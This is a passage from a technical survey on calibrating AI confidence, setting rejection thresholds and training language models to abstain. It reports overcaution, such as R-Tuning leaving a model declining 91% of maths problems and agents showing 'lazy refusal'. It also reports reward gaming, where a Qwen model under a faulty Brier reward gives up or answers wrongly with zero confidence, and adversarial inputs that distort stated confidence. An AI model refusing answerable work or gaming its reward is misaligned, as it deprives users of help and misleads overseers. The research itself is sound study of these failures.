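A developer can therefore reduce overconfidence by copying the model's answer into the user's message before asking how likely it is to be right. This takes an extra query but doesn't require answers marked right or wrong, or access to the model's internals. The benefit varies by model. For Llama 3.1 70B, moving the answer changed the ECE of stated percentages by only 2 points, which was not significant. The new prompt produces a new score instead of converting the old one, so it may also improve or worsen the ranking.

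### Models that hide their probabilities

Many companies use a language model only through an interface that returns text, so they are in the same position as the users Yu and colleagues had in mind. OpenAI's interface, for example, did not give Hu the token probabilities of GPT-5.4-mini. A developer can instead prompt the model to include a confidence in its output and apply temperature scaling to that. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) describes a method that inverts the softmax to turn these stated probabilities back into scores, then divides the scores by a temperature. For a yes-or-no question, a stated confidence of 95% corresponds to a score difference of 2.9. A temperature of 2 halves that difference, which lowers the confidence to 81%.

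In Hu's test, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability for all six general-purpose models, but token probability was better at ranking their wrong answers below their right ones. Recalibration can't improve a ranking, so a developer who can see only stated confidence has to work with the worse one.

Some interfaces hide a model's probabilities but let developers add a bias to a token's score. Suppose a model still answers "yes" after a developer subtracts 2 from that token's score. If "no" is the only alternative and the model always picks the higher score, the original probability of "yes" was at least 88%. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses queries like this, which reveal only whether a probability is above a threshold. The results are enough to estimate calibration and fit a temperature without working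 out the probability of any single output.

### When the questions change

A correction reflects how confidence related to accuracy in the marked examples it was fitted on. If a model is right 85% of the time on trivia and 60% of the time on law when it reports 90% confidence, a correction fitted on trivia will leave it overconfident about law. The confidence module that Jia and Van hamme trained on audiobooks failed in this way on unfamiliar recordings, until they retrained it on transcripts from the new source.

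Xiao and colleagues tested this on four language models that had been through preference training. They fitted a temperature on general, medical and elementary science questions, and then applied it to new questions of the same kinds and to a different set of school science questions. They also tried fine-tuning the models on the correct answers to 3,000 of the familiar questions. The table gives ECE in percentage points:

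| Model | Questions | No correction | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | Familiar | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 |
| | Unfamiliar | 12.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | Familiar | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| | Unfamiliar | 8.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Familiar | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| | Unfamiliar | 13.3 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Familiar | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| | Unfamiliar | 13.2 | 9.9 | 4.2 |

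On familiar questions, the temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error. On the unfamiliar set, it worked at least as well for Llama and Vicuna but removed only 12% of the error for OLMo and 25% for Mistral. A developer could not have predicted from the familiar questions which models would keep the benefit. Fine-tuning held up better for OLMo and Mistral, but it requires access to the network.

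This was a mild change, since both sets contained exam questions with listed answers. All four models were also more accurate on the unfamiliar set, which left less overconfidence to correct. A fitted temperature could do much worse on harder questions from a new field.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive than the base version to how a question was worded. A correction fitted on one wording may therefore be less reliable on another, particularly for the models that need correcting most.

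The surest remedy is to label some answers from the new source and refit the correction. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a recalibration method that adapts to a new kind of data using a few unlabeled examples.

Refitting doesn't help if someone chooses the inputs to mislead. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) found that manipulated inputs could lower average stated confidence by up to 30% and often also changed the answers. Common defences were largely ineffective or made the problem worse. The models tested, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are now old, but the ranking argument applies to newer ones too. If manipulation gives a right answer the same low score as a wrong one, no correction of that score can separate them.

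## Where should the threshold be set?

Whether a calibrated confidence of 85% is high enough depends on what a right output is worth and how much harm a wrong one does. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best rejection rule for a system whose probabilities are known.

### The cost rule

Let a right output gain G, a wrong one cost C, and declining bring nothing. If an output has a probability p of being right, acting on it is worth pG − (1 − p)C on average. That is above zero when:

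p > C / (G + C)

Suppose an automated directory service, which connects callers to the person or business they name, loses ten times as much on a misrouted call as it earns on a correctly routed one. With G = 1 and C = 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. A call with a 95% chance of being routed correctly earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 on average, while one with an 85% chance loses 0.65. The rule works only if the recogniser's confidence scores are calibrated. If it assigns 95% to calls that it gets right 85% of the time, the service will put them all through and lose an average of 0.65 on each.

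Declining often has a value of its own, D, which is negative if it annoys the caller or takes up an operator's time. The threshold then becomes (C + D) / (G + C). If handing a caller to an operator loses as much as a correct routing gains, D is −1 and the threshold falls to 9/11, or 82%.

The probability only has to be accurate near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a system with an 80% threshold, which makes the same decision whether the probability is 88% or 96%.

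Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate at each threshold. Suppose the directory service lowers its threshold from 91% to 90% and accepts another 2% of its calls. About 9.5% of those calls will be wrong, which adds 0.19 percentage points of errors. If the probabilities are calibrated, adding up such steps from 100% down to any threshold gives the error rate at that threshold, without anyone marking calls as right or wrong.

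### Why rare words get a lower threshold

One threshold is enough if every right output has the same value and every wrong one the same cost. Spoken term detection, which searches recordings for words or phrases that a user types in, shows what happens when they don't. Its usual score is the term-weighted value. For a term that occurs N times in T seconds of audio, it is:

value = right detections / N − β × false alarms / (T − N)

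The system's score is the average over all terms. It is 1 for a perfect system and 0 for one that reports nothing, and false alarms can make it negative. The *OpenKWS13 Keyword Search Evaluation Plan* (2013), from the US standards institute NIST, sets the penalty for a false alarm at a tenth of the value of a correct detection and assumes that a term has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any given second. Together, these give the constant β = 0.1 × (10,000 − 1) = 999.9.

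A right detection therefore gains G = 1/N, and a false alarm costs C = β/(T − N). Putting these into the cost rule gives:

threshold = βN / (T + (β − 1)N)

For ten hours of audio, T is 36,000, and the thresholds are:

| Occurrences in ten hours | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 0.93 |

With NIST's stated penalty of 0.1 for a false alarm and reward of 1 for a correct detection, the simple rule gives a threshold of 0.1/1.1, or 9%. The formula gives the same threshold for a term that occurs at the assumed rate of 3.6 times in ten hours. The threshold is higher for more frequent terms because each occurrence counts for less, while the penalty for a false alarm stays about the same.

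These thresholds follow from a choice about what users want. The score gives as much credit for finding the only mention of a rare name as for finding all 500 mentions of a common word. That might suit an investigator looking for one name better than someone counting how often callers complain.

Miller, Kleber and colleagues derived this threshold in *Rapid and Accurate Spoken Term Detection* (2007) for the system that scored highest on telephone speech in NIST's 2006 evaluation. N isn't known in advance, so the system estimates it by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the candidate detections of a term and scaling the total to allow for occurrences that the search pruned. Miller and colleagues found that a separate threshold for each term was critical. But on development recordings, the best possible threshold for each term would have raised the score from 0.852 to 0.902 in English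 and from 0.343 to 0.440 in Mandarin, where the recogniser made about twice as many errors.

Karakos, Schwartz and colleagues (2013), in *Score Normalization and System Combination for Improved Keyword Spotting*, measured how much the separate thresholds help. They kept one threshold for all terms, 1/e or about 0.37, and adjusted each score s instead:

adjusted s = s^(−1 / log threshold of the term)

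A score equal to the term's threshold always becomes 1/e. For a term with a threshold of 0.12, a score of 0.30 becomes 0.57, and the system accepts it. For a term with a threshold of 0.58, the same score becomes 0.11, and the system rejects it. The table gives the term-weighted value, multiplied by 100, on test recordings.

| Language | One threshold on raw posteriors | Threshold for each term |
|---|---|---|
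| Cantonese | 46.8 | 57.3 |
| Pashto | 35.9 | 44.1 |
| Turkish | 48.1 | 58.7 |
| Tagalog | 43.5 | 54.6 |
| Vietnamese | 41.8 | 52.9 |

A more complex method that learned from several features of each detection changed these results by less than one point. Karakos and colleagues note that the formula is optimal only if the scores are true posteriors and N is known. If a recogniser's scores are biased for some terms, a different threshold may work better even when N is known.

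Other speech researchers tried to make a single threshold suit any sequence of words. Rivlin, Cohen and colleagues (1996), in *A Phone-Dependent Confidence Measure for Utterance Rejection*, computed a posterior for each phone and averaged these over the utterance. On spoken company names, the measure rejected about as well as a garbage model when each phone counted equally, but much worse when each frame did. This averaging makes scores comparable between long and short names, but it doesn't help when mistakes on some names do more harm than mistakes on others.

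### Learning the costs from conversations

NIST could choose its own penalties for errors, but the designer of a telephone service has to find out how errors affect a conversation. Many designers kept a default threshold. Nuance's speech recogniser had a default of 45 on a scale from 0 to 100, and its manual strongly advised against changing it. If that score were a calibrated probability, a threshold of 45% would imply that a wrong output is only 0.8 times as bad as a right one is good. A common rule of thumb treated a misunderstanding as twice as bad as a rejection, because the user needs at least one more turn to correct it. If the rejected output would have been correct, this gives a threshold of 67%.

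Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, estimated the costs from recorded conversations instead. They had tried the idea on an earlier system in *Modeling the cost of misunderstanding errors in the CMU Communicator dialog system*. The new study used RoomLine, a system for booking conference rooms that rejected any utterance with a confidence below 0.3. Forty-six participants each carried out up to ten booking tasks, producing 449 conversations with 8,278 user turns.

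For each conversation, they calculated the average number of items, such as a date or a room size, that the system took in correctly and incorrectly per turn. They fitted a logistic regression to predict from these averages whether the user got the right booking. The fitted weights show how much one more correct item per turn raises the log odds of success and how much one more incorrect item lowers them.

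They wanted separate costs for different points in the conversation, but RoomLine had 71 dialogue states, far too many to estimate costs for each from 449 conversations. They therefore grouped the states by hand into three kinds. For each kind, they simulated every threshold, weighted the numbers of right and wrong items using the regression, and chose the threshold with the highest total. The fourth column below shows the result of applying the cost rule to the same weights.

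| System's question | Weight of a right item | Weight of a wrong item | Threshold from the cost rule | Best threshold on RoomLine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ("How may I help you?") | 0.58 | −0.37 | 39% | 0 |
| Yes or no | 3.39 | −0.62 | 15% | 0 |
| Other specific question | 2.53 | −3.56 | 58% | 0.61 |

After an open question or a yes-or-no question, the best policy was to accept every answer. For yes-or-no questions, any threshold up to 0.6 gave nearly the same result, because most answers had high confidence. A wrong item hurt more than a correct one helped only after specific questions, such as when the booking should start.

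The result for open questions looks odd beside the 39% from the cost rule because the confidence model was poorly calibrated. It had learned from earlier calls in which long utterances were mostly attempts to explore the system's limits, so it gave long utterances low scores. The study's participants, however, used them for ordinary requests. One asked for a room for forty people with a network connection and a projector. The system recognized all three details but gave the utterance a confidence of 0.14 and rejected it. RoomLine wrongly rejected 17.4% of utterances after open questions, compared with about 2% after other questions.

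Bohus and Rudnicky estimated that removing the threshold for open questions would admit another 0.35 correct items and 0.15 incorrect ones per turn. About 70% of the items the old threshold had blocked were correct, well above the 39% needed. Raising the threshold for specific questions would remove 0.06 correct items and 0.08 incorrect ones per turn. Only 43% of those were correct, so rejecting them helps. Choosing thresholds by their measured effect thus corrected for a miscalibrated score without recalibrating it.

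Together, the new thresholds would raise the share of successful bookings from 82.8% to 87.2%, according to the regression. The researchers did not test this with new users, who might behave differently under the new thresholds. Some of the weights are also very uncertain. The weight of a wrong item was statistically indistinguishable from zero after both open and yes-or-no questions. But the best thresholds were the same when the researchers fitted each half of the data separately.

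The weights are also correlations, so they may not measure how much harm each error causes. When the researchers predicted the length of successful conversations instead, those with more wrong items after open questions tended to be slightly shorter. Mistakes are unlikely to save time. More probably, users who put several details into one request finished sooner and also gave the system more items to get right or wrong.

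A threshold of zero suits a system that can catch mistakes in other ways, such as by asking the user to confirm. A system that acts on its output immediately, like the directory service that connects the call, has no later chance to catch a mistake.

### Limiting the error rate instead

Learning the costs this way requires hundreds of conversations with a known outcome, which few developers of language models have. The costs can also be hard to compare, because an error and a rejection may have different units, such as harm to a patient and a doctor's time (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*). A developer can avoid naming costs by setting a maximum error rate among the answers and maximizing coverage, or by setting a minimum coverage and minimizing errors. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) similarly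 sets two limits on how often the system may decline.

Franc and colleagues proved that the best strategy has the same form whether the system is given a penalty for rejecting, a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage. It accepts inputs with a risk below some threshold and rejects those above it. If the system accepted an input with a 30% risk and rejected an equally common one with a 20% risk, swapping the two decisions would reduce errors and keep coverage the same. When many inputs have exactly the threshold risk, the system may have to accept a random share of them to meet its target.

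But the three approaches can set the threshold in very different places. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on 50 questions, 80% on another 30 and 40% on the last 20. With a maximum error rate of 10%, it can answer the first 50 and 25 of the next 30, even though it has a 20% chance of getting each of those 25 wrong. Now suppose the model improves to 99% on the 50 easy questions. It can then answer all 30 of the middle group and three of the hardest, each of which it will probably get wrong. Under the cost rule, getting better at easy questions would not change which hard questions the model answers.

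A developer who sets a maximum error rate also has to check that the system keeps to it. Conformal methods do this with a set of questions whose answers someone has marked, and they work with any confidence score. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, sampled several answers to each question and used the number that agreed as the score. With n marked questions and a limit α, they choose the lowest threshold that satisfies:

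(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

For example, if the marked set has 199 questions and the limit is 5%, the system may give at most 9 wrong answers on that set. The calculation adds one more wrong answer in case the system gets the next question wrong, which makes 10 out of 200, or 5%.

The guarantee requires the marked questions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Drawing them all at random from the same source ensures this. The limit also holds only on average over possible marked sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that lets through more errors than the limit allows.

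In tests with Gemini Pro, the method kept errors within the limit. On questions with long answers, it abstained much less than methods based on the probability of the wording, and it did about as well as those methods on short trivia answers.

The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. A model that answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong has an error rate of 5% by this definition, although half of its answers are wrong. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit the error rate among the answers given, which is what matters to someone reading them. For each candidate threshold, they compute an upper bound on that rate. The simpler of their two bounds is:

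upper bound = observed error rate + √(log(1/γ) / (2 × answers given))

Here γ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. To be 95% sure that all the bounds hold when comparing 20 thresholds, a developer divides the 5% by 20, so γ is 0.25%. If one threshold lets through 500 answers and 20 are wrong, the observed error rate is 4%, but the first upper bound is 11.7%. The second, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is about 7%. With a limit of 10%, this threshold would fail under the first bound but pass under the second. The method picks the threshold with the highest coverage among those that pass. If none pass, it reports that the limit can't be met.

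Dong and Shinnou report that the method kept errors within the chosen limits for seven language models, while the models still answered a large share of the questions. However, their proof requires dividing the 5% by the number of thresholds and fixing the list of thresholds in advance. The algorithm they print skips the division and takes the candidate thresholds from the marked data, so the proof doesn't cover it.

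Neither method needs a calibrated score, because the marked questions show directly how many errors each threshold lets through. But the score must separate right answers from wrong ones, or the system can meet the guaranteed error rate only by declining almost every question. The guarantee also applies to the average across all questions, not to each topic, so an overall error rate of 5% could be 2% on trivia and 20% on law. If users start asking more about law, the new questions are no longer exchangeable with the marked ones, and the guarantee no longer holds.

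### Telling the model the payoffs

A language model's prompt can also include the scoring. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) told models that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. It also asked them to give their confidence in each answer and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Under this scoring, the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds (1 + 0.4) / (1 + 1), or 70%.

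Whenever a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess so they could count the right answers it had withheld. They compared the prompt with a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and with a threshold on stated confidence set to give the same coverage. The table shows results on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects.

| Model | Method | Questions answered | Wrong among answers | Right answers kept |
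|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain instruction | 29.0% | 22.0% | 46.8% |
| | Confidence threshold | 56.4% | 32.3% | 82.2% |
| | Payoffs and principles | 56.4% | 35.5% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain instruction | 70.4% | 32.5% | 83.6% |
| | Confidence threshold | 70.6% | 33.0% | 85.2% |
| | Payoffs and principles | 70.6% | 32.2% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain instruction | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.6% |
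| | Confidence threshold | 44.7% | 57.1% | 63.9% |
| | Payoffs and principles | 44.7% | 51.5% | 80.5% |

The plain instruction leaves each model to choose its own threshold, and the models answered anywhere from 70% of the questions to almost none. Announcing the payoffs produced more reasonable coverage for all three models. It worked much better than the confidence threshold for Llama, slightly better for Gemini, and slightly worse for GPT-5 mini. Zong and colleagues report that it targeted errors 28.7% better on average, but nearly all of that improvement comes from Llama.

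None of the models followed the payoffs exactly. If a model answered only when its chance of being right was above 70%, fewer than 30% of its answers would be wrong. The models' actual shares of wrong answers were between 32% and 52%. Overconfidence could explain this, since a model that overestimates its chances will answer too often even if it applies the rule perfectly.

A test with extreme payoffs shows that GPT-5 mini wasn't applying the rule at all. This version of the prompt left out the five principles. The coverage figures are calculated from the other rates the researchers report.

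| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Threshold from the cost rule | Questions answered | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 69% | 41.8% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 75% | 44.5% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 43% | 28.5% |

Multiplying the penalty for a wrong answer by 100 had almost no effect. Raising the reward for abstaining did have an effect, but the model still answered 43% of the questions when "I don't know" was worth 40 times as much as a right answer. Zong and colleagues cite earlier work that also found language models often fail to adjust to larger penalties. The model did resemble the cost rule in one way, because multiplying all three payoffs by the same number changed little.

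The payoffs still influenced the model. When the researchers removed them from the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions instead of 56%, and the share of wrong answers rose from 36% to 43%. Removing the request for a confidence cut coverage to 25%. A developer can therefore use payoffs to make a model more or less cautious, but has to measure the resulting error rate, because it can't be calculated from the numbers in the prompt. To apply a particular cost ratio, it is safer to have the model report a confidence, recalibrate it and compare it with the threshold in ordinary code. (Scoring rules that penalise wrong answers during training or on benchmarks are a separate matter, because they can change the model itself.)

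### Who knows the costs?

Companies that made speech recognisers usually left application developers to set the costs of different outcomes. *Confidence threshold tuning* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2006), a Microsoft patent application, describes how to choose a threshold by estimating the expected number of dialogue turns, with a cost for each possible outcome. *Interface for setting confidence thresholds for automatic speech recognition and call steering applications* (Marcus, Smith and Ulug, 2014), a Nuance patent, describes a screen on which a designer moves a threshold along a curve of the system's performance. NIST likewise recommends that keyword systems report log likelihoods, so that the same system can be evaluated for applications where the terms are more or less common.

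A general chatbot has no such designer for each use. Zong and colleagues give the example of someone who has been injured and asks how long they have to file a complaint. A wrong answer could lose them the case, whereas a law student who asks the same question for revision would lose a mark. For the student, an error might do only as much harm as a right answer does good, so a model that is 80% sure should answer. If an error would do the injured person 50 times as much harm as a right answer would do good, the threshold is 98% and the model should decline. No single threshold suits both people, and the wording may not show which of them is asking.

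The cost rule requires knowing how often the model is right, which the developer can measure, and what depends on the answer, which only the user knows. The developer could show the user a calibrated confidence and let them decide whether to rely on the answer, but a confidence calibrated on trivia may be wrong for legal deadlines. A company that builds a legal or medical service on a general model knows roughly what its users have at stake and can grade answers to their questions. If the model's developer gives it access to a usable score, the company can set its own threshold, as the designer of a telephone service does. Otherwise it can only describe the stakes in the prompt, and the test on GPT-5 mini suggests that even a hundredfold difference in the penalty for an error may have almost no effect.

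## Can a model be trained to abstain?

Payoffs stated in the prompt had little effect on GPT-5 mini, but a developer can also build payoffs into training. Unlike a confidence threshold, which filters outputs the model has already produced, training changes what the model produces. Speech engineers took a first step towards this in the 1990s, when they trained garbage models with a penalty for the recogniser's mistakes.

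### Garbage models fitted to a cost

Ordinary training makes a garbage model match stray speech as closely as possible, whether or not that improves the recogniser's decisions. Villarrubia and Acero, in *Rejection Techniques for Digit Recognition in Telecommunication Applications*, kept a garbage model of this kind for a telephone service that recognised the ten Spanish digits, but adjusted its score:

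adjusted score = a × log P(X|garbage) + b

The constant b works like an entry penalty, and a scales the differences between garbage scores. For digits spoken alone, they chose both constants to minimise a weighted sum of three rates: digits misrecognised, digits rejected, and other speech accepted as a digit. The weights reflected how often callers said something other than a digit and what the application needed. The adjustment cut the weighted total by up to 20% for digits spoken alone and by 12% for digits surrounded by other speech.

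De la Torre and Acero (1994), in *Discriminative training of garbage model for non-vocabulary utterance rejection*, trained the garbage model itself to minimise a weighted count of errors. On telephone recordings this gave a lower weighted error count than ordinary training, and a designer could tune the system for a new application by changing the error weights. Both methods changed only the garbage side of the comparison, so they could not help the recogniser tell one digit from another.

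### A recogniser that marks doubtful words

Training a whole neural network to abstain can also change how well it transcribes. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, did this with Whisper-Tiny, a small version of Whisper. They added a placeholder token that the recogniser can write in place of words it can't make out. To measure the result, they defined the Reliability-Aware Score:

score = (right words − ordinary errors − α × words under placeholders) / words spoken

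Ordinary errors are wrong, missing and extra words. One placeholder can cover several words in a row, at a cost of α for each.

The researchers set α with a listening test. Participants saw the true transcript of a medical or meeting recording beside two imitations of a recogniser's output. One contained errors, and the other had placeholders in place of those errors and a few correct words. The researchers estimated α at 0.5064 from 980 judgements by 42 people about which imitation was more reliable. At that value, the versions with placeholders scored only 0.046 higher on average, which corresponds to a 51% chance under the fitted formula that a listener would prefer them. The preference was therefore weak, even though the placeholders in the test covered every error, which no real system could manage.

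The scoring rule gives one point for a right word and deducts one point for an error and 0.5064 points for a placeholder. The recogniser should therefore write a word whenever its chance of being right exceeds (1 − 0.5064)/2, or about 25%. A medical service might want a much higher threshold, and Huang and colleagues recommend fitting α to each application.

The researchers trained Whisper-Tiny in two stages. First, they had it transcribe the training recordings, replaced its errors and omissions with placeholders, and fine-tuned it on the edited transcripts. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produced eight transcripts of each recording and training made those with rewards above the group's average more likely.

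The table shows results on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks, and on recordings that mix English and Mandarin. The threshold method put a placeholder wherever Whisper's confidence was low.

| Method | English: right words | English: score | Mixed: right words | Mixed: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Tiny | 93.6% | 0.8603 | 58.7% | −0.1093 |
| Confidence threshold | 93.5% | 0.8650 | 56.0% | −0.0650 |
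| First training stage | 92.8% | 0.8696 | 65.2% | 0.4054 |
| Both training stages | 93.8% | 0.8811 | 73.9% | 0.4786 |
| Placeholder on every original error | 93.6% | 0.9031 | 58.7% | 0.3772 |

The last row shows perfect filtering of the original output, which requires the true transcript. On the audiobooks, the trained recogniser achieved 49% of the improvement possible with perfect filtering, and the threshold achieved 11%. The share of correct words barely changed, so most of the gain came from fewer errors or less heavily penalised ones.

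The much larger gain on mixed speech is weaker evidence for learned abstention. The trained recogniser beat perfect filtering, which is possible only if its transcription improved. Its share of right words rose by 15 percentage points. Correcting a wrong word both removes an error and adds a right word, so this improvement accounts for roughly 0.30 of the 0.59 gain. Huang and colleagues did not compare the recogniser with a Whisper-Tiny fine-tuned on the same recordings without placeholders, which might have achieved much of the same gain.

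The method helped more when the audio was poor. Training raised the score by 0.266 on speech mixed with equally loud noise, compared with 0.021 on clean audiobooks.

### Fine-tuning on questions the model gets wrong

An early method for language models resembles the first of these stages. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had a model answer every question in a training set and compared its answers with the correct ones. It then fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, each followed by "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong.

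On three sets of unanswerable questions, the resulting Llama-type models declined to answer 87% to 99%. Models with ordinary fine-tuning declined 1% to 35%, even though the prompt allowed them to refuse.

The researchers also compared training a model to express doubt with filtering a normally trained model's answers by confidence. In this version of the training, they sampled ten answers to each training question and marked the half of the questions with the least agreement as unsure. For the filter, they fine-tuned a model normally, sampled ten answers to each test question and used their agreement as the confidence. The model trained to express doubt did better in all 12 comparisons of average precision, which is high when the most confident answers are right. On factual questions from unfamiliar fields, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 80.9 with this training and 69.1 with the filter.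 Part of the gain came from improved accuracy.

The side effect can be severe. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a version of R-Tuning that replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" if all 256 of the model's sampled answers were wrong. They trained the model on factual questions and tested it on school maths. The original model got 83.0% of the maths problems right. After R-Tuning, it abstained on 91.3% and got 2.4% right.

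Some of this damage came from fine-tuning itself rather than from learning to abstain. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions cut maths accuracy to 16.3%. Many of the abstentions therefore probably replaced answers that the ordinarily fine-tuned model would have got wrong, though a user would still have been much better off with the original model.

### Rewarding abstention more than a wrong answer

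Fine-tuning uses a single list of questions that the model couldn't answer when the developer drew it up, and the list can become outdated as the model's abilities change during training. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring the model's current answers. Wei and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and compared each response with others to the same question, as in the Whisper experiment.

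Suppose a model gives n responses to a question, of which R are right and W are wrong. The average reward is (R − W)/n. An abstention earns 0, which is above average only if wrong answers outnumber right ones. Training therefore encourages abstention on questions where fewer than half of the model's attempts succeed and discourages it where more than half do. This matches the 50% threshold that the cost rule gives for these payoffs. If an abstention earned −1, like a wrong answer, it could never earn more than a guess.

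The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The abstention rates are calculated from the other two columns.

| Method | Documents in the prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| R-Tuning | No | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
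| No training | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| R-Tuning | Yes | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention. Compared with that reward, the three-way reward lowered the share of right answers by 7.8 points and the share of wrong answers by 28.9 points when the model was given documents. It also caused little needless abstention on the maths problems, where the model abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

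Changing the reward for abstaining moves the balance. On one question set, with documents, Wei and colleagues found:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold from the cost rule | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They call the reward of 0 the best because it gives the highest value of right answers minus wrong ones, a measure that, like the reward, values an abstention at 0. If an abstention is worth half a right answer, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off, and that moderate values reduced wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

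Several methods from 2026 replace the fixed reward. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for each question, using the model's other responses to estimate how likely the model is to know the answer. This beat the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, but it did not reduce accuracy.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) studies models that search for information over several steps. Declining takes much less work than searching, so these models tend towards "lazy refusal", the paper's term. The paper's reward for abstaining is lower on questions the model can probably answer, and falls further when the model starts declining too often.

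An abstention is more useful if it explains what information is missing. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for declining an unanswerable question and for correctly identifying what is missing. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model was competitive with much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, on unanswerable questions.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

All these rewards build a threshold into the model. A developer can instead train the model to answer every question and state an accurate confidence, and set the threshold later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version of this RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If q is the stated confidence, the reward is:

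- right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
- wrong answer: −q²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward reaches its maximum, p², when q equals p. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Without the point for a right answer, the best average reward would be −p(1 − p). This is zero when p is zero, so a model could get a perfect score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in them. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, where the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the Brier score alone fell to nearly zero.

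Doubling the Brier penalty while keeping the point for a right answer produced a subtler failure. The best average reward is then p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative for p below 50%, so a deliberate error pays on hard questions. The table shows the Qwen model's accuracy on questions about a set of documents, some of which the researchers had removed:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
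| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

In some experiments the model learned to write "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The reward had made giving up a better strategy than trying to answer, though the result could be mistaken for modesty. The double penalty did no such harm on one set of maths problems but destroyed accuracy on another, so a developer can't assume that the first test will expose a faulty reward.

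Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B. They also trained a second model to judge the ordinary model's finished answers, so that they could compare training directly with filtering. The table shows results for models trained on questions about documents.

| Measure | Questions | Ordinary training | With separate judge | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Familiar | 63.0% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
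| Calibration error | Familiar | 37 points | 7 points | 3 points |
| Discrimination | Familiar | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy | Six other sets | 53.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error | Six other sets | 46 points | 24 points | 21 points |
| Discrimination | Six other sets | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The judge did almost as well as RLCR on familiar questions. RLCR's main advantage was better discrimination on unfamiliar questions, though its calibration error there was still large. For models trained on maths, the judge was better than RLCR at spotting errors on familiar problems, with discrimination of 0.78 versus 0.67. RLCR matched the judge when Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model beforehand on written examples of reasoning about doubt, but the model's accuracy on other subjects then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

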